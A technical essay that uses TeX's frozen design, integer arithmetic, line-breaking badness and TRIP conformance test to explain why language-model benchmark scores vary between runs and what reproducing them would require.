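# What TeX's frozen design and fixed-point arithmetic suggest for reproducing AI evaluation scores

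## What has to be the same when a result is reproduced

TeX is a program for typesetting books and papers, especially mathematical ones. Donald Knuth began it at Stanford University in 1977, after the proofs of his own textbook came back looking poor. An author types plain text mixed with commands, and TeX works out where every line and page ends. According to *TEX*, a history of the program by Beeton, Berry and Walden, Knuth also wanted documents to come out the same far into the future. Computers of the day differed in how they handled fractions, so around 1980 Knuth's group gave TeX its own arithmetic, which did not depend on the machine. Knuth (1982) opened the text of the rewritten program by stating its purpose, which was to produce identical output on a great variety of computers.

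The test scores of language models, the programs behind chatbots, come with no such assurance. A benchmark is a set of questions with a method of scoring, and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. If the same model is run twice on the same benchmark, the percentage may change, for reasons that range from the type of chip to the rule that picks the answer out of the text. TeX's history suggests that good design could remove some of this variation. How much depends on what "the same result" means, which is easier to see by following one question through to the score.

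### From question to score

GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level word problems, with 1,319 test questions. For example, if the problem is to find how much money a farmer takes in by selling nine eggs at two dollars each, the answer key holds the number 18.

The harness, the software that puts benchmark questions to a model and scores the answers, first places each question in a prompt template. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the templates used for mathematics problems. The one for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 opens with a line telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant, followed by a marker for the user's turn, an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and then the problem. The template for two DeepSeek models has no opening line but ends with a marker that starts the model's reasoning. Some templates also place worked examples before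 the question, and the order of the examples can affect the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU to the model Qwen3-8B, with the same five examples in five different orders. The scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model's weights are the numbers that training produced, about eight billion of them in Qwen3-8B. The computer multiplies and adds with these weights, layer by layer, to calculate one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. A selection rule picks one token, and the computer appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Each choice becomes part of the input to all later ones, so a single changed token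 can alter the rest of the answer.

Generation stops at an end marker or at a length limit that the harness sets. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The short limit cut off every answer, nearly always before the number appeared.

The harness has to find the final answer in the model's text, where 18 may appear as "18", "$18" or "18.0". Verma scored the same saved set of GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes caught a number from the middle of the working. After extraction, the scorer compares each answer with the key, marks it right or wrong, and averages over the questions.

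All of this belongs to the specification, which is everything another person must be told to run the same computation. Verma's list for an exact replay includes the versions of the weights and tokenizer, the exact bytes of the template, the software and driver versions, the chip model and number of chips, and the number format. It also includes the order of earlier requests, the other requests the server was processing at the time, and the extractor. Verma cautions that even a complete record does not guarantee an exact replay, though it makes differences visible. Published work often reports far less. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues of papers that used locally run language models. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the software that executed the model.

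### Choosing the next token

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It is also called "temperature 0", after a setting T that divides the logits before the softmax, so that a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). Lowering T shifts probability towards the most probable token, which has all of it in the limit as T approaches 0. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer.

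Sampling picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The computer lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. A draw of 0.4999 gives the first token. With a known seed, sampling is therefore as deterministic as greedy decoding. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) formalize it this way in *Vosti*, treating the token as a fixed function of the logits and the state of the sampler.

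Under either rule, a tiny difference in the probabilities can change which token is chosen. If a slightly different calculation puts the first token's probability at 0.4998, the same draw of 0.4999 now gives the second token. Under greedy decoding, the choice can change at a near-tie, a step where the two most probable tokens have almost equal probability, because a change in the last digit can reverse their order.

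### Four levels of sameness

Two runs of a benchmark can agree in four ways, from strictest to loosest:

1. Same bits: every logit at every step is bit-identical, which means equal in every binary digit and not merely close.
2. Same tokens: the answers match token for token, though the logits behind them may differ slightly.
3. Same verdict: the wording may differ, but the scorer marks each question the same way in both runs.
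4. Same score: the averages agree within a stated error, and individual questions may flip.

Given one selection rule, one seed and one scorer, a stricter kind of agreement guarantees the looser ones, but not the reverse. *BlockLock* (2026), which presents a method for making a model's output independent of the other requests on the server, checks logits and tokens separately, because rounding can change the logits without changing the greedy choice. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports separate agreement rates over ten runs for the raw text and the extracted answer. The answers were far more stable than the text, though still with instability of up to 15%. Verdicts on individual questions can also change while the average barely moves. When Verma switched on prefix caching, which reuses stored calculations for a repeated opening of the prompt, the text changed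 on 34 to 47% of GSM8K questions. Between 1.1 and 2.0% of the questions went from right to wrong, but enough others went from wrong to right that the net change was close to zero.

A programmer looking for a fault in the software that runs a model is best served by reproducing the same bits, because a wrong sum may not change the tokens until two candidates are nearly tied. Qin and colleagues define determinism at this level. They call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state get bit-identical logits, and the same tokens, at every position that both reach. This definition holds the machine and the software constant, so it is weaker than TeX's requirement that output match across machines. A system that is wrong in the same way every time can also meet it.

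An auditor can often check a model by comparing tokens. This can reveal whether a provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, has secretly substituted a cheaper version. In the method of *DiFR* (2025), the auditor re-runs requests on a trusted copy with the same seed, which leaves an honest provider's tokens little room to differ. The method measures how far the output strays from the reference and allows for numerical noise, so the match doesn't have to be perfect. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each from the proper one almost without error.

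Researchers who compare two models question by question need the verdict on each question to stay the same. Leaderboard readers usually need only the same overall score, provided its error is stated. AIME'24, a mathematics competition set, has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.33 percentage points and scores from a single run cannot differ by just one point. On GSM8K, each answer is worth 0.08 points.

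Verma's scheme has three levels, the strictest of which requires identical tokens or output bytes. This report treats the bits of the underlying numbers as a separate level because TeX's method works on them. Knuth also had to decide what must match. Beebe explains in *Extending TEX and METAFONT with floating-point arithmetic* (2007) that every copy of TeX must break lines and pages in the same places, but a letter's horizontal position may differ by a few units too small to see.

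### Why the order of addition matters

Logits can differ even when the weights and the prompt are the same, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation. It stores a number as a limited count of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three decimal digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format has room only for 1,250, so the remaining 3.4 is lost. How much is lost depends on the order in which numbers are added. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In another of the article's examples, adding four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different results, although the true sum is zero.

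Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of fraction. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. The number of fraction bits determines the gap between neighboring representable numbers. Just above 1.0, that gap is 1/128 (about 0.0078) in BF16, about 0.001 in FP16, and about 0.00000012 in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. This is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so adding 1.0 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0, because 0.0016 is less than half the gap. Adding 0.0027 then leaves the total at 1.0 for the same reason. The true sum is 1.0043, so both results are wrong, by different amounts.

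In FP32 the two orders give the same result. More digits make such differences rarer but don't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and the last digits of that sum depend on the order even in FP32.

The same additions, done in the same order under the same rounding rule, give the same bits every time. But each layer of a model adds up thousands of products, and a graphics chip divides such a sum among many small processors. The order in which the chip adds the terms, called the reduction order, can change with the type of chip, the number of chips, or the number of requests in progress.

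### Counting in fixed units

TeX avoids the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which represents quantities as integer multiples of one small fixed unit. Its unit for lengths is the scaled point (sp), which is 1/65,536 of a printer's point. *Chapter 10. Dimensions* (1982), from Knuth's draft of the TeX manual, gives the wavelength of visible light as roughly 100 sp, so the eye can't see an error of a few units.

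In units of 1/65,536, the three numbers from the example become 105, 177 and 65,536. The computer rounds each one once, separately, before adding any of them. It then adds whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order.

| Order of addition | Running total in BF16 | Running total in units of 1/65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then 1.0 | 0.0043, then 1.0078 | 282, then 65,818 |
| 0.0016 + 1.0, then 0.0027 | 1.0, then 1.0 | 65,641, then 65,818 |
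| 0.0027 + 1.0, then 0.0016 | 1.0, then 1.0 | 65,713, then 65,818 |

The total of 65,818 units stands for 1.00430. Some of that accuracy comes from the extra bits rather than from counting in units, since TeX's numbers occupy 32 bits and BF16's only 16. FP32 is a fairer comparison, and the sum that depends on order in FP32 does not in fixed point: 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 become 6,554, −6,554 and 13,107, which add up to 13,107 in any order. Addition and subtraction need no further rounding, but multiplying or dividing fractions still does, and TeX's routines have to specify exactly how it is done.

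One drawback of fixed-point arithmetic is its limited range. TeX rejects lengths of 16,384 points (about 5.76 metres) or more. That is plenty for a page, but Beebe shows how easily an intermediate result can reach the limit. Multiplying 220 points, about the length of a finger, by 75 makes TeX stop with an overflow error.

Small numbers also lose relative precision in fixed point. The value 0.0016 becomes 105 units, an error of 0.14%. The value 0.00002 becomes a single unit, an error of 24%, and anything below half a unit becomes zero. Although BF16 is coarse, it keeps the rounding error of a stored number under 0.4% from about 10⁻³⁸ up to about 3 × 10³⁸, because the exponent adjusts to the number's size. This loss of precision hardly matters for lengths on paper. Integers would also work for neural networks if every number could share one exponent, but, as Thinking Machines points out, these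 networks often add large and small numbers together.

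## How TeX computes with integers so that every machine breaks lines alike

Knuth published TeX's program as a text for people to read, in 1,380 numbered sections that mix explanation with code. Most of the arithmetic is in sections 99 to 109, headed *Arithmetic with scaled dimensions*. Knuth explains at the start of these sections that line breaks and even page breaks might fall in different places if different versions of TeX rounded some quantities differently. He therefore asks anyone who implements TeX to follow the calculations exactly.

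This was a practical worry in 1982. According to Beebe, x × y could differ from y × x on early Cray computers, and x + x could differ from 2 × x on Pr1me machines. IEEE 754, the standard that made floating-point arithmetic somewhat more consistent, only became final in 1985. Adding and multiplying whole numbers was much safer, since any two computers would agree as long as the result was small enough to store, but division needed more care.

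### Rules for whole numbers

TeX's main calculations use only integers below 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) in magnitude, which fit in a 32-bit computer word. TeX limits lengths to 2³⁰ − 1 scaled points (just under 16,384 points) so that the sum of any two still fits. It checks for overflow when it multiplies but not when it adds or subtracts lengths, because Knuth thought the danger too remote to justify a few dozen extra tests. An extreme document could still make a total overflow, and the result might then depend on the machine.

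TeX divides only when both numbers are nonnegative, because computers can round negative results differently. Half of −7 is −3.5, which a computer may round to −3 or −4. Programmers often speed up division by two by shifting the binary digits one place to the right, but Knuth points out in *Fixed-Point Glue Setting* (1982) that this shortcut fails for negative odd numbers. Pascal's division turns −7 into −3, while the shift turns it into −4 on machines that store negative numbers in the usual way.

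To avoid dividing a negative number, TeX's routine for dividing a length by an integer makes a negative length positive, divides, and then restores the sign. The routine for halving adds 1 to any odd number first, so the division leaves no remainder. Half of 7 becomes 4, and half of −7 becomes −3. Knuth says the program may still divide a negative number in three places, which he calls harmless. A user who sets TeX's time or year to a negative value can cause a few more such divisions, but these only affect diagnostic messages.

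Multiplying a length by a fraction n/d is also a problem, because multiplying by n first could overflow, as in Beebe's example of 220 points times 75, and dividing by d first would lose accuracy. TeX's routine splits the length into a multiple of 32,768 and a remainder. To take 75/100 of 220 points, it starts from 14,417,920 sp, which is exactly 440 × 32,768. It multiplies 440 by 75 to get 33,000, divides by 100 to get 330, and multiplies by 32,768 to get 10,813,440 sp, or 165 points. If the split leaves a remainder, the routine carries it down as in long division.

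### Reading and printing decimals

Authors write lengths as decimals, and few decimals are whole numbers of scaled points. One tenth of a point is 6,553.6 sp. TeX's reading routine works in units half the size of a scaled point, so that there are 131,072 of them in a point, and it drops the remainder at every division. For ".1" it takes these steps:

1. 1 × 131,072 = 131,072, and dividing by 10 gives 13,107.
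2. 13,107 + 1 = 13,108, and dividing by 2 gives 6,554.

Adding 1 before halving rounds the result to the nearest scaled point. If there are more digits, the routine starts from the last one. For ".15", the 5 gives 5 × 131,072 ÷ 10 = 65,536. The routine adds 131,072 for the 1 and divides by 10 again to get 19,660. Adding 1 and halving then gives 9,830, the nearest integer to the true value of 9,830.4. The method rounds correctly for up to 17 digits.

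TeX also has to print lengths, for instance into a file that it will read on a later run. A length of 6,554 sp is exactly 0.100006103515625 points. TeX prints it as 0.1, the simplest decimal that its reading routine converts back to 6,554, so a length doesn't change when TeX writes it to a file and reads it back. Beebe credits this guarantee partly to the restriction to 16 fractional bits, and mentions Knuth's article about the conversion, *A simple program whose proof isn't*. The cruder printing routine in Knuth's 1982 draft would have printed 0.10001, which also reads back as 6,554.

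### Badness

TeX calls the adjustable space between words *glue*. Each piece of glue has a natural width and an amount by which it can stretch or shrink. If a line falls short of the right margin by a length t, and its spaces can stretch by s in total, the TeX manual defines its *badness* as 100(t/s)³. A line that uses all its stretch has a badness of 100, and one that needs twice as much has 800.

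The program calculates something slightly different. Dropping remainders again, it computes

r = (297 × t) ÷ s

badness = (r³ + 131,072) ÷ 262,144

The divisor 262,144 is 2¹⁸, and TeX uses 297 because its cube is 99.94 × 2¹⁸, so the two steps together come close to the manual's formula. Adding 131,072, half the divisor, rounds the final result to the nearest whole number.

If a line is 1 point short (t = 65,536) and has 2 points of stretch (s = 131,072), then 297t is 19,464,192. Dividing by s gives 148.5, which TeX truncates to 148. The cube of 148 is 3,241,792. Adding 131,072 and dividing by 262,144 gives 12.87, which TeX truncates to 12. The manual's formula gives 12.5.

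| Stretch needed ÷ stretch available | r | TeX's badness | 100(t/s)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 297 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 445 | 336 | 337.5 |
| 2 | 594 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 891 | 2,698 | 2,700 |

Other checks keep the numbers below 2³¹. If t is more than 7,230,584 sp (about 110 points), multiplying it by 297 would overflow, so the routine divides s by 297 instead or, if s is small, sets the badness to 10,000, which TeX treats as infinite. The badness is also 10,000 if r is more than 1,290, because its cube would be too large. The function can return at most 1,095 different values.

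Badness is only a rule of thumb for how ugly a line looks, so Knuth saw no need to compute it with the greatest possible accuracy. The approximation still ensures that, for a given amount of stretch, a line with a larger gap to fill never gets a lower badness. Every copy of TeX must also get the same number.

The more accurate badness, 12.5, would be worse here because computers could round it differently, whereas Knuth's routine gives 12 on all of them. Floating-point arithmetic can represent 12.5 exactly, but the line-breaking code needs a whole number. Pascal, the language of Knuth's program, rounds a half away from zero, which gives 13, while the default rule in IEEE 754 rounds it to the even neighbor, 12. With less tidy ratios, two computers could also get different results because their calculations differ in the last digit.

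### How badness decides where lines end

TeX's line-breaking method can turn a difference as small as that between 12 and 13 into a large one. Knuth and Michael Plass devised the method in 1977 and improved it in 1980. Knuth explains in *Breaking paragraphs into lines*, another part of the program, that it amounts to finding the shortest path through a network. Each point in the network is a place where a line may end, and each link between two points is a possible line. The length of a link is the line's *demerits*, and TeX picks the breaks with the lowest total over the whole paragraph.

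TeX calculates a line's demerits by adding a fixed line penalty to its badness and squaring the sum. *Line-breaking algorithm* (Collier, 2005) reproduces a user's log in which a line with a badness of 86 had 9,216 demerits. That is (10 + 86)², so the line penalty was 10. TeX then adds any penalties for breaking at a particular place or for hyphens in consecutive lines.

TeX also sorts lines into four classes, because a cramped line looks odd next to a loose one. A line with a badness of 12 or less is *decent*. Above 12, a line that has to shrink is *tight*, and one that has to stretch is *loose*, or *very loose* if its badness is over 99. The classes from least to most spacing are tight, decent, loose, and very loose, and TeX adds extra demerits when neighboring lines are more than one class apart. In the same log, a very loose line with a badness of 958 followed a tight one. It had 947,024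 demerits, which is 968² plus the extra 10,000.

Suppose the line from the worked example, 1 point short with 2 points of stretch, follows a tight line. With a badness of 12 it is decent, and its demerits are 22² = 484. With a badness of 13 it is loose, which is two classes away from tight, so TeX adds 10,000 and its demerits are 23² + 10,000 = 10,529. If the best alternative way to break the paragraph has 5,000 more demerits in total than the breaks that include this line at badness 12, a computer that gets 12 keeps the line and a computer that gets 13 switches to the alternative.

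The next line then starts with a different word, which changes its badness and may make the paragraph a line longer. The extra line can push text onto the next page and make page numbers in the index wrong. Similarly, when a near-tie in greedy decoding resolves differently, the changed token alters all the text after it.

Badness also determines which breaks TeX considers. TeX makes up to three passes through a paragraph. On the first, it adds no hyphens of its own and rejects any line whose badness exceeds a set threshold. If no complete set of breaks survives, it tries again with hyphenation and a second threshold. If that fails too, it makes a last pass that treats every line as having some extra stretch. Wermuth shows in the journal *TUGboat* that the first two passes can give different numbers of lines, and that this difference has no upper limit if paragraphs can be any length. If the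 first threshold is 100 and only one set of breaks survives the first pass, raising the badness of one of its lines from 100 to 101 sends the whole paragraph to the second pass.

TeX keeps running totals of word widths, adding and subtracting small differences as it moves from one possible break to the next, rather than adding up each possible line from scratch. Because the order of addition doesn't matter with integers, these totals always equal the sums TeX would get by starting over. If two routes to the same break have equal demerits and end with lines of the same class, Knuth's code keeps the one it examined later.

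### Floating point for the spaces within a line

Once TeX has chosen the breaks, it stretches or shrinks each line to the right width. To stretch a line, it divides the missing length by the total stretch to get the *glue ratio*, then multiplies the stretch of each space by that ratio. Knuth allows floating-point numbers in this calculation. He writes in section 109 that it has no effect on TeX's decisions, so its exact rounding isn't critical for consistent results. The 1982 draft already included this exception to integer arithmetic.

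Suppose TeX has to spread 65,536 sp (1 point) over three spaces that can each stretch by 1 point, so the glue ratio is one third. TeX keeps a running total from the start of the line and rounds it to a whole number at each space, which gives 21,845, then 43,691, then 65,536. The spaces therefore grow by 21,845, 21,846 and 21,845 sp, and the line is exactly the right width. Rounding each space separately would have left it 1 sp short. A computer with different floating-point arithmetic might round one of the totals the other way, which accounts for the invisible shifts in letter position that Beebe mentions. Two machines may therefore produce output files that differ in a few bits even though every line and page break agrees.

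The separation isn't perfect, because the glue ratio, a floating-point number, still affects one small decision here. In a table of contents, a row of dots often connects a title to its page number. TeX repeats the dot as many times as will fit, and the space available depends on the glue ratio. When the space holds exactly thirty dots, an error of 1 sp could remove the last one. Knuth's code adds 10 sp to the space before counting, with a comment that this compensates for floating-point rounding. Rounding can still change the count when the space is 10 sp too small for another dot, but such gaps are much rarer than exact fits.

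A more serious consequence of the exception is that TeX has to hide the result. A document can contain its own programs, and a program that could read how far a space had stretched could base a choice on that number. Clasen explains in *Purging TeX from floating-point arithmetic* that this is why nobody can safely add a general `\lastnode` command, which would give a document access to the last item in the list that TeX is building. Mackay (2006), in *Crosscompilation of TeX*, reproduces a complaint from David Kastrup, who calls the lack of access a major roadblock for quite a few applications. Kastrup adds that floating-point glue makes even the output of the trip test, Knuth's conformance test for TeX, vary from system to system. Mackay defends the design by arguing that TeX files are meant to last as archives.

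### Replacing the last floating-point numbers

Kastrup saw two ways to lift the restriction: accept the differences between systems, or use fixed-point arithmetic for glue as well. Knuth had published a fixed-point method in 1982. *Fixed-Point Glue Setting* is written for small computers that can add 32-bit numbers but can multiply and divide only by powers of two or by positive integers below 2¹⁵. It replaces the glue ratio t/s with three integers a, b and c. For a space that can stretch by x, the actual stretch is

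f(x) = ⌊⌊x ÷ 2ᵃ⌋ × c ÷ 2ᵇ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Dividing by 2ᵃ brings x below 2¹⁶, and c is at most 2¹⁵, so the product stays below 2³¹. The multiplier c is 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ × t/s rounded up, which partly makes up for the two places where the formula rounds down.

In the example with three spaces, the method gives a = 1, b = 15, and c = 21,846, which is 65,536 ÷ 3 rounded up. Each space has x = 65,536. Halving x gives 32,768, and multiplying that by 21,846 and dividing by 2¹⁵ gives a stretch of 21,846 sp. The three spaces together stretch by 65,538 sp, which is 2 sp too much, but the error is the same on every computer. Knuth worked out that the error for a line with n spaces is at most about n/32,000 of the largest single stretch. A lone space that stretches by 20 inches would be off by less than 1/1,600 of an inch.

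The code needed some changes before it could go into TeX. Glue ratios can be negative in unusual cases, which the short program doesn't handle, and the method requires the largest stretch of any single space on the line, which TeX doesn't normally calculate. Clasen made the changes and knew of nobody who had done so before. They are in a change file, a list of replacements that a tool applies to Knuth's program without altering the original. The resulting program contains no floating-point variables.

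Even so, Clasen had to patch one file outside Knuth's text. Most people run TeX by using a package called web2c to translate it from Pascal into C, and web2c had its own definition of the glue ratio as a floating-point number. Clasen did not write the `\lastnode` command, although it was now possible. The official program, frozen since 1990, still uses floating-point glue.

Knuth's division of the work suggests that other software needs exact arithmetic for any number that a decision depends on. Exact here means that every machine gets the same bits, even if the result, like a badness of 12, is slightly off the true value. A number that only affects where the ink goes can vary within a tolerance, as long as no later decision depends on it. This rule is more demanding for language models, which can also run in integers, because almost every number they compute affects the choice of the next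 token.

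## How TeX was frozen, and what the freeze left out

Integer arithmetic makes computers agree on line breaks only if they all run the same program. If Knuth had moved the boundary between decent and loose lines from a badness of 12 to 15, some old paragraphs would have gotten new line breaks on every machine. TeX therefore had to stop changing. In the 1982 draft of the program, Knuth already called himself "firmly committed" to keeping it frozen, although he saw plenty of room for enhancements.

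The commitment lasted until August 1989, when Knuth agreed at a Stanford meeting of the TeX Users Group (TUG) to one last set of changes. Knuth (1989) admits in *The New Versions of TEX and METAFONT* that he had wrongly expected ordinary text input to need no more than 128 different characters, which leaves no room for most accented letters.

Knuth froze TeX again on 3 October 1990. In *The future of TEX and METAFONT*, he declared his work on it finished and ruled out further changes "except to correct extremely serious bugs" (Knuth, 1990). The freeze also covered METAFONT, his program for drawing letters, and Computer Modern, the typefaces he made with it. He wanted them all to stay unchanged so that a document processed a century later would still come out the same.

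TeX was then at version 3.1. Each new version adds a digit of π, so the next ones were 3.14, 3.141 and 3.1415, and there can never be a version 4. METAFONT's version numbers approach e in the same way. When Knuth dies, TeX's version number is to become π. After that, nobody may change the program, and any remaining bugs will be treated as permanent features.

Knuth also wrote that he had spent thousands of hours making the systems produce "essentially identical results on all computers". He could have promised the same line and page breaks, but not identical output files, because TeX uses floating-point arithmetic for glue.

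### One owner and a reserved name

Knuth alone decides what counts as a bug, and he does not intend ever to delegate the job. He reviews the reports at intervals and pays the first person to find each real bug. The reward doubled every year until he stopped the increases in 1990, and it is still $327.68 (2¹⁵ cents).

Anyone may use Knuth's code to build a better typesetting program, but nobody may call the result TeX unless it conforms completely to Knuth's own system. The name is a trademark of the American Mathematical Society. Under the notice that Knuth (1982) put at the top of the program, people may copy the file only if they leave it unchanged. Adaptations for a particular computer go into a separate change file, like the one Clasen used to make TeX's glue fixed-point. Knuth also asked TUG's members to put severe pressure on anyone who breaks the naming rule.

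A similar rule protects the fonts. TeX never uses the shapes of letters, only a small file for each font that lists the letters' widths, heights and other measurements. A font may use a Computer Modern name only if this file is identical to Knuth's, so switching between two fonts with the same name can't move a line break.

### The TRIP test

Knuth wrote a conformance test called TRIP, a fixed input with a known output, to check whether a program deserves the name TeX. *A torture test for TEX* (Knuth, 1990) explains its design. Knuth had noticed that even a large application typically uses at most about half of the instructions in a compiler, so a program can seem sound for months before anyone finds a fault in the other half. He therefore made TRIP as different as possible from anything a normal author would write. In his experience, the first version of such a test reaches about 90% of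 the code. He then counts how often each instruction runs and adds more unusual input until over 99% of the code has run at least once.

TRIP's input file turns E into a character that isn't a letter and makes the asterisk act like a space. The test's only font has no printable characters. The file builds boxes with negative widths and includes deliberate errors to test whether TeX recovers. It sets the page height to 16383.99999237060546875 points, half a scaled point below the 16,384 points at which TeX rejects a length. Two lines check the arithmetic directly. TeX must read a length of 100/65,536 of an inch as 7,227 scaled points, then multiply it by 65,536 and divide by 9 to get exactly 803 points.

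The person testing an implementation builds a special version of TeX with prescribed settings, including a very small memory, and runs it twice. The second run starts from tables that the first one saved. The tester then compares the results, including the log files, screen messages and a readable listing of the typeset pages, with Knuth's copies.

The nearest thing to a definition of "essentially identical" is Knuth's list of the differences he allows. Dates, file names, help messages and memory statistics may vary. Glue ratios and the small shifts that place accents over letters may also vary, because both depend on the machine's rounding. Letters and ruled lines must appear in "almost the same positions" on the page. All other numbers in the log's descriptions of boxes must agree exactly, because TeX computes them with integers.

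Knuth had to work out TRIP's correct output by hand, which took many hours, and he admits that he did not check every number. He had used the same method on a compiler in 1960, and people later found only two bugs in the compiler. One had been visible in the test output, but he had overlooked it. If TRIP's expected output contains such an error, an implementation has to reproduce the error to pass.

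Passing TRIP isn't enough either. According to the TeX FAQ's *How can I be sure it's really TeX?*, distributors also try new versions on real documents, because TRIP doesn't test for any real-world problem. Knuth's second condition for using the name TeX is that the implementer must be happy with how the implementation works.

Knuth has accepted at least one difference that isn't on his list. TeX Live, a collection of TeX programs, packages and fonts that the user groups release every year, runs TRIP on its own version of TeX. The test gives two different hyphenations for one word. Knuth's program stores both, although it can only use the later one, and reports two entries in the log. TeX Live's version overwrites the first and reports one. The difference can't change how any document comes out, and Knuth said it was fine.

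Tectonic's developers, whose program is a modernized descendant of TeX, changed the TRIP test. They complain in a comment in the Tectonic Project's *tectonic 0.16.8* that TRIP fixes the precise wording on the screen, so nobody can improve TeX's user interface and still pass. They were free to change the test because their program has another name. Their criticism is fair, because a conformance test that compares everything a program prints also freezes things that have no effect on the result.

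### Five bugs in seven years

Knuth handles bug reports in rounds he calls tuneups. The last three were in 2008, 2014 and 2021, and the next is due in 2029, so each gap is a year longer than the last. Knuth (2021) describes the latest round in an article translated into Czech as *Úpravy TeXu v roce 2021*. Volunteers led by Karl Berry sifted the reports and passed on more than 250, compared with just over twenty in 2014. In *Recent News* (2021), Knuth says he needed three weeks to get through them. He found five bugs in TeX serious enough for a reward.

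Four of them involved error handling or a person typing at the terminal. Two could crash TeX after an unusual sequence of keystrokes. Another made TeX appear to hang, because it was waiting for a reply to an error message that it had written only to the log. In the fourth, TeX reported an error in the definition of a macro (a command that an author builds from other commands) but did not discard enough of the faulty definition.

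The fifth could in theory have affected an ordinary document. TeX had accepted a form of macro definition that its manual forbids, and Knuth changed the program to match the manual. A document that relied on the old behavior would have worked for some 35 years and would now stop with an error, though Knuth doubts that any such document exists.

In another case, Knuth changed the manual to match the program. Sophie Alpert pointed out in 2018 that the manual's account of spacing in formulas was wrong, and he rewrote several pages. The freeze didn't settle every question in advance, because TeX is specified by both a program and a book, and when they disagree somebody has to decide which one to correct.

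The corrected program is version 3.141592653. Knuth says there is practically no chance that the changes affect any existing document, and that users can upgrade or not, as they like. TUG keeps a list of newer bug reports, which Knuth isn't expected to see before the next tuneup, and he may decide that they are not bugs. One entry concerns fractions with a thick bar, which TeX surrounds with too much space. According to the note on that entry, the behavior "cannot be changed at this late date". TeX's successors don't have to wait for a tuneup. A fix for a crash first reported in 2022 has already gone into several of them, but not into the original.

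### What can still change

Knuth deliberately left macro packages on the input side and device drivers on the output side open to change, and in the 1990 statement he welcomed better ones. An unchanged source file run through an unchanged TeX can therefore still produce different pages.

Macro packages probably matter most. LaTeX, the best known, supplies the commands for titles, sections and references that most authors use, and thousands of smaller packages add to it. Their maintainers can change them at any time. For instance, the Association for Computing Machinery's paper style now requires a country in each author's affiliation, so an older paper without one no longer compiles.

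Fonts other than Knuth's can change too. If a new version of a font has slightly wider letters, the badness of every line changes. TeX also loads data files of hyphenation patterns, which determine where it may divide words in a given language. Revising one of these files can change which breaks are available to the frozen line-breaking method.

The date printed on a paper can change even if nobody updates anything, because LaTeX's `\today` command prints the date on which the computer processes the file. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, rebuilds PDFs from the authors' source files when readers request them. The help page *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?* warns that the printed date then has nothing to do with when the paper was written. One paper submitted in 1999 carried a date in 2013 and later one in 2018.

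Finally, a printer driver has to convert TeX's output into a form that a printer or screen can show. *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?*, another arXiv help page, gives differences between drivers as one reason for refusing ready-made PostScript files. Some drivers ignored Adobe's conventions for structuring these files, and the files usually contained fonts drawn for a single resolution.

arXiv measured the combined effect when it moved from the 2020 release of TeX Live to the 2023 release. It recompiled papers written for the older one, and about 95% compiled without failing. But nearly 60% came out with changes on several pages, and only about 35% were identical or differed on a single page, often because of the date. Knuth's 2021 corrections fall between the two releases, but by his account they affect practically no documents. Nearly all the differences must have come from the software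 around the frozen core.

### Recompiling old documents

Nobody has the authority to freeze thousands of packages, so the TeX community keeps old copies. TeX Live preserves every yearly release in a public archive, both as first released and in its final state after a year of updates. The archive also has snapshots for individual days. A user can install several releases side by side and choose the one from the year a document was written.

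arXiv does the same on its own servers. It has kept every TeX installation it ever used, and processes each paper with the one that was current when the author submitted it. This preserves the paper's appearance, apart from things like `\today`. It is also somewhat at odds with another reason that arXiv gives for collecting source files, which is that automatic reprocessing can repeatedly "rejuvenate" old papers with new features such as links.

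For years, authors had little chance of repeating arXiv's processing on their own computers. According to *Legacy Submission System*, the old software tried several versions of TeX until one worked. It also loaded an unrequested package for clickable links and supplied about 70 packages of its own, many of them outdated. The new software makes fewer such changes and records the details of each build in a file so that other services can repeat the build.

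A yearly label doesn't identify an installation completely, so the specification has to include the day as well. Overleaf (2026), an online editor for LaTeX, and arXiv both use TeX Live 2025, but arXiv's copy dates from 3 August 2025 and Overleaf's from 27 October. A document may behave differently on the two if it uses a package that changed between those dates.

Old copies also need upkeep. In a mailing-list thread called *Texlive old install support*, Warren MacEvoy complained that many old documents would need an expert to rebuild them, and that an archived release had failed to install because of a checksum error. A respondent suggested installing from the archived disk images instead. Karl Berry explained in *Stable, reproducible, scriptable TexLive installation* that CTAN, the main package archive, generally holds no old versions of anything.

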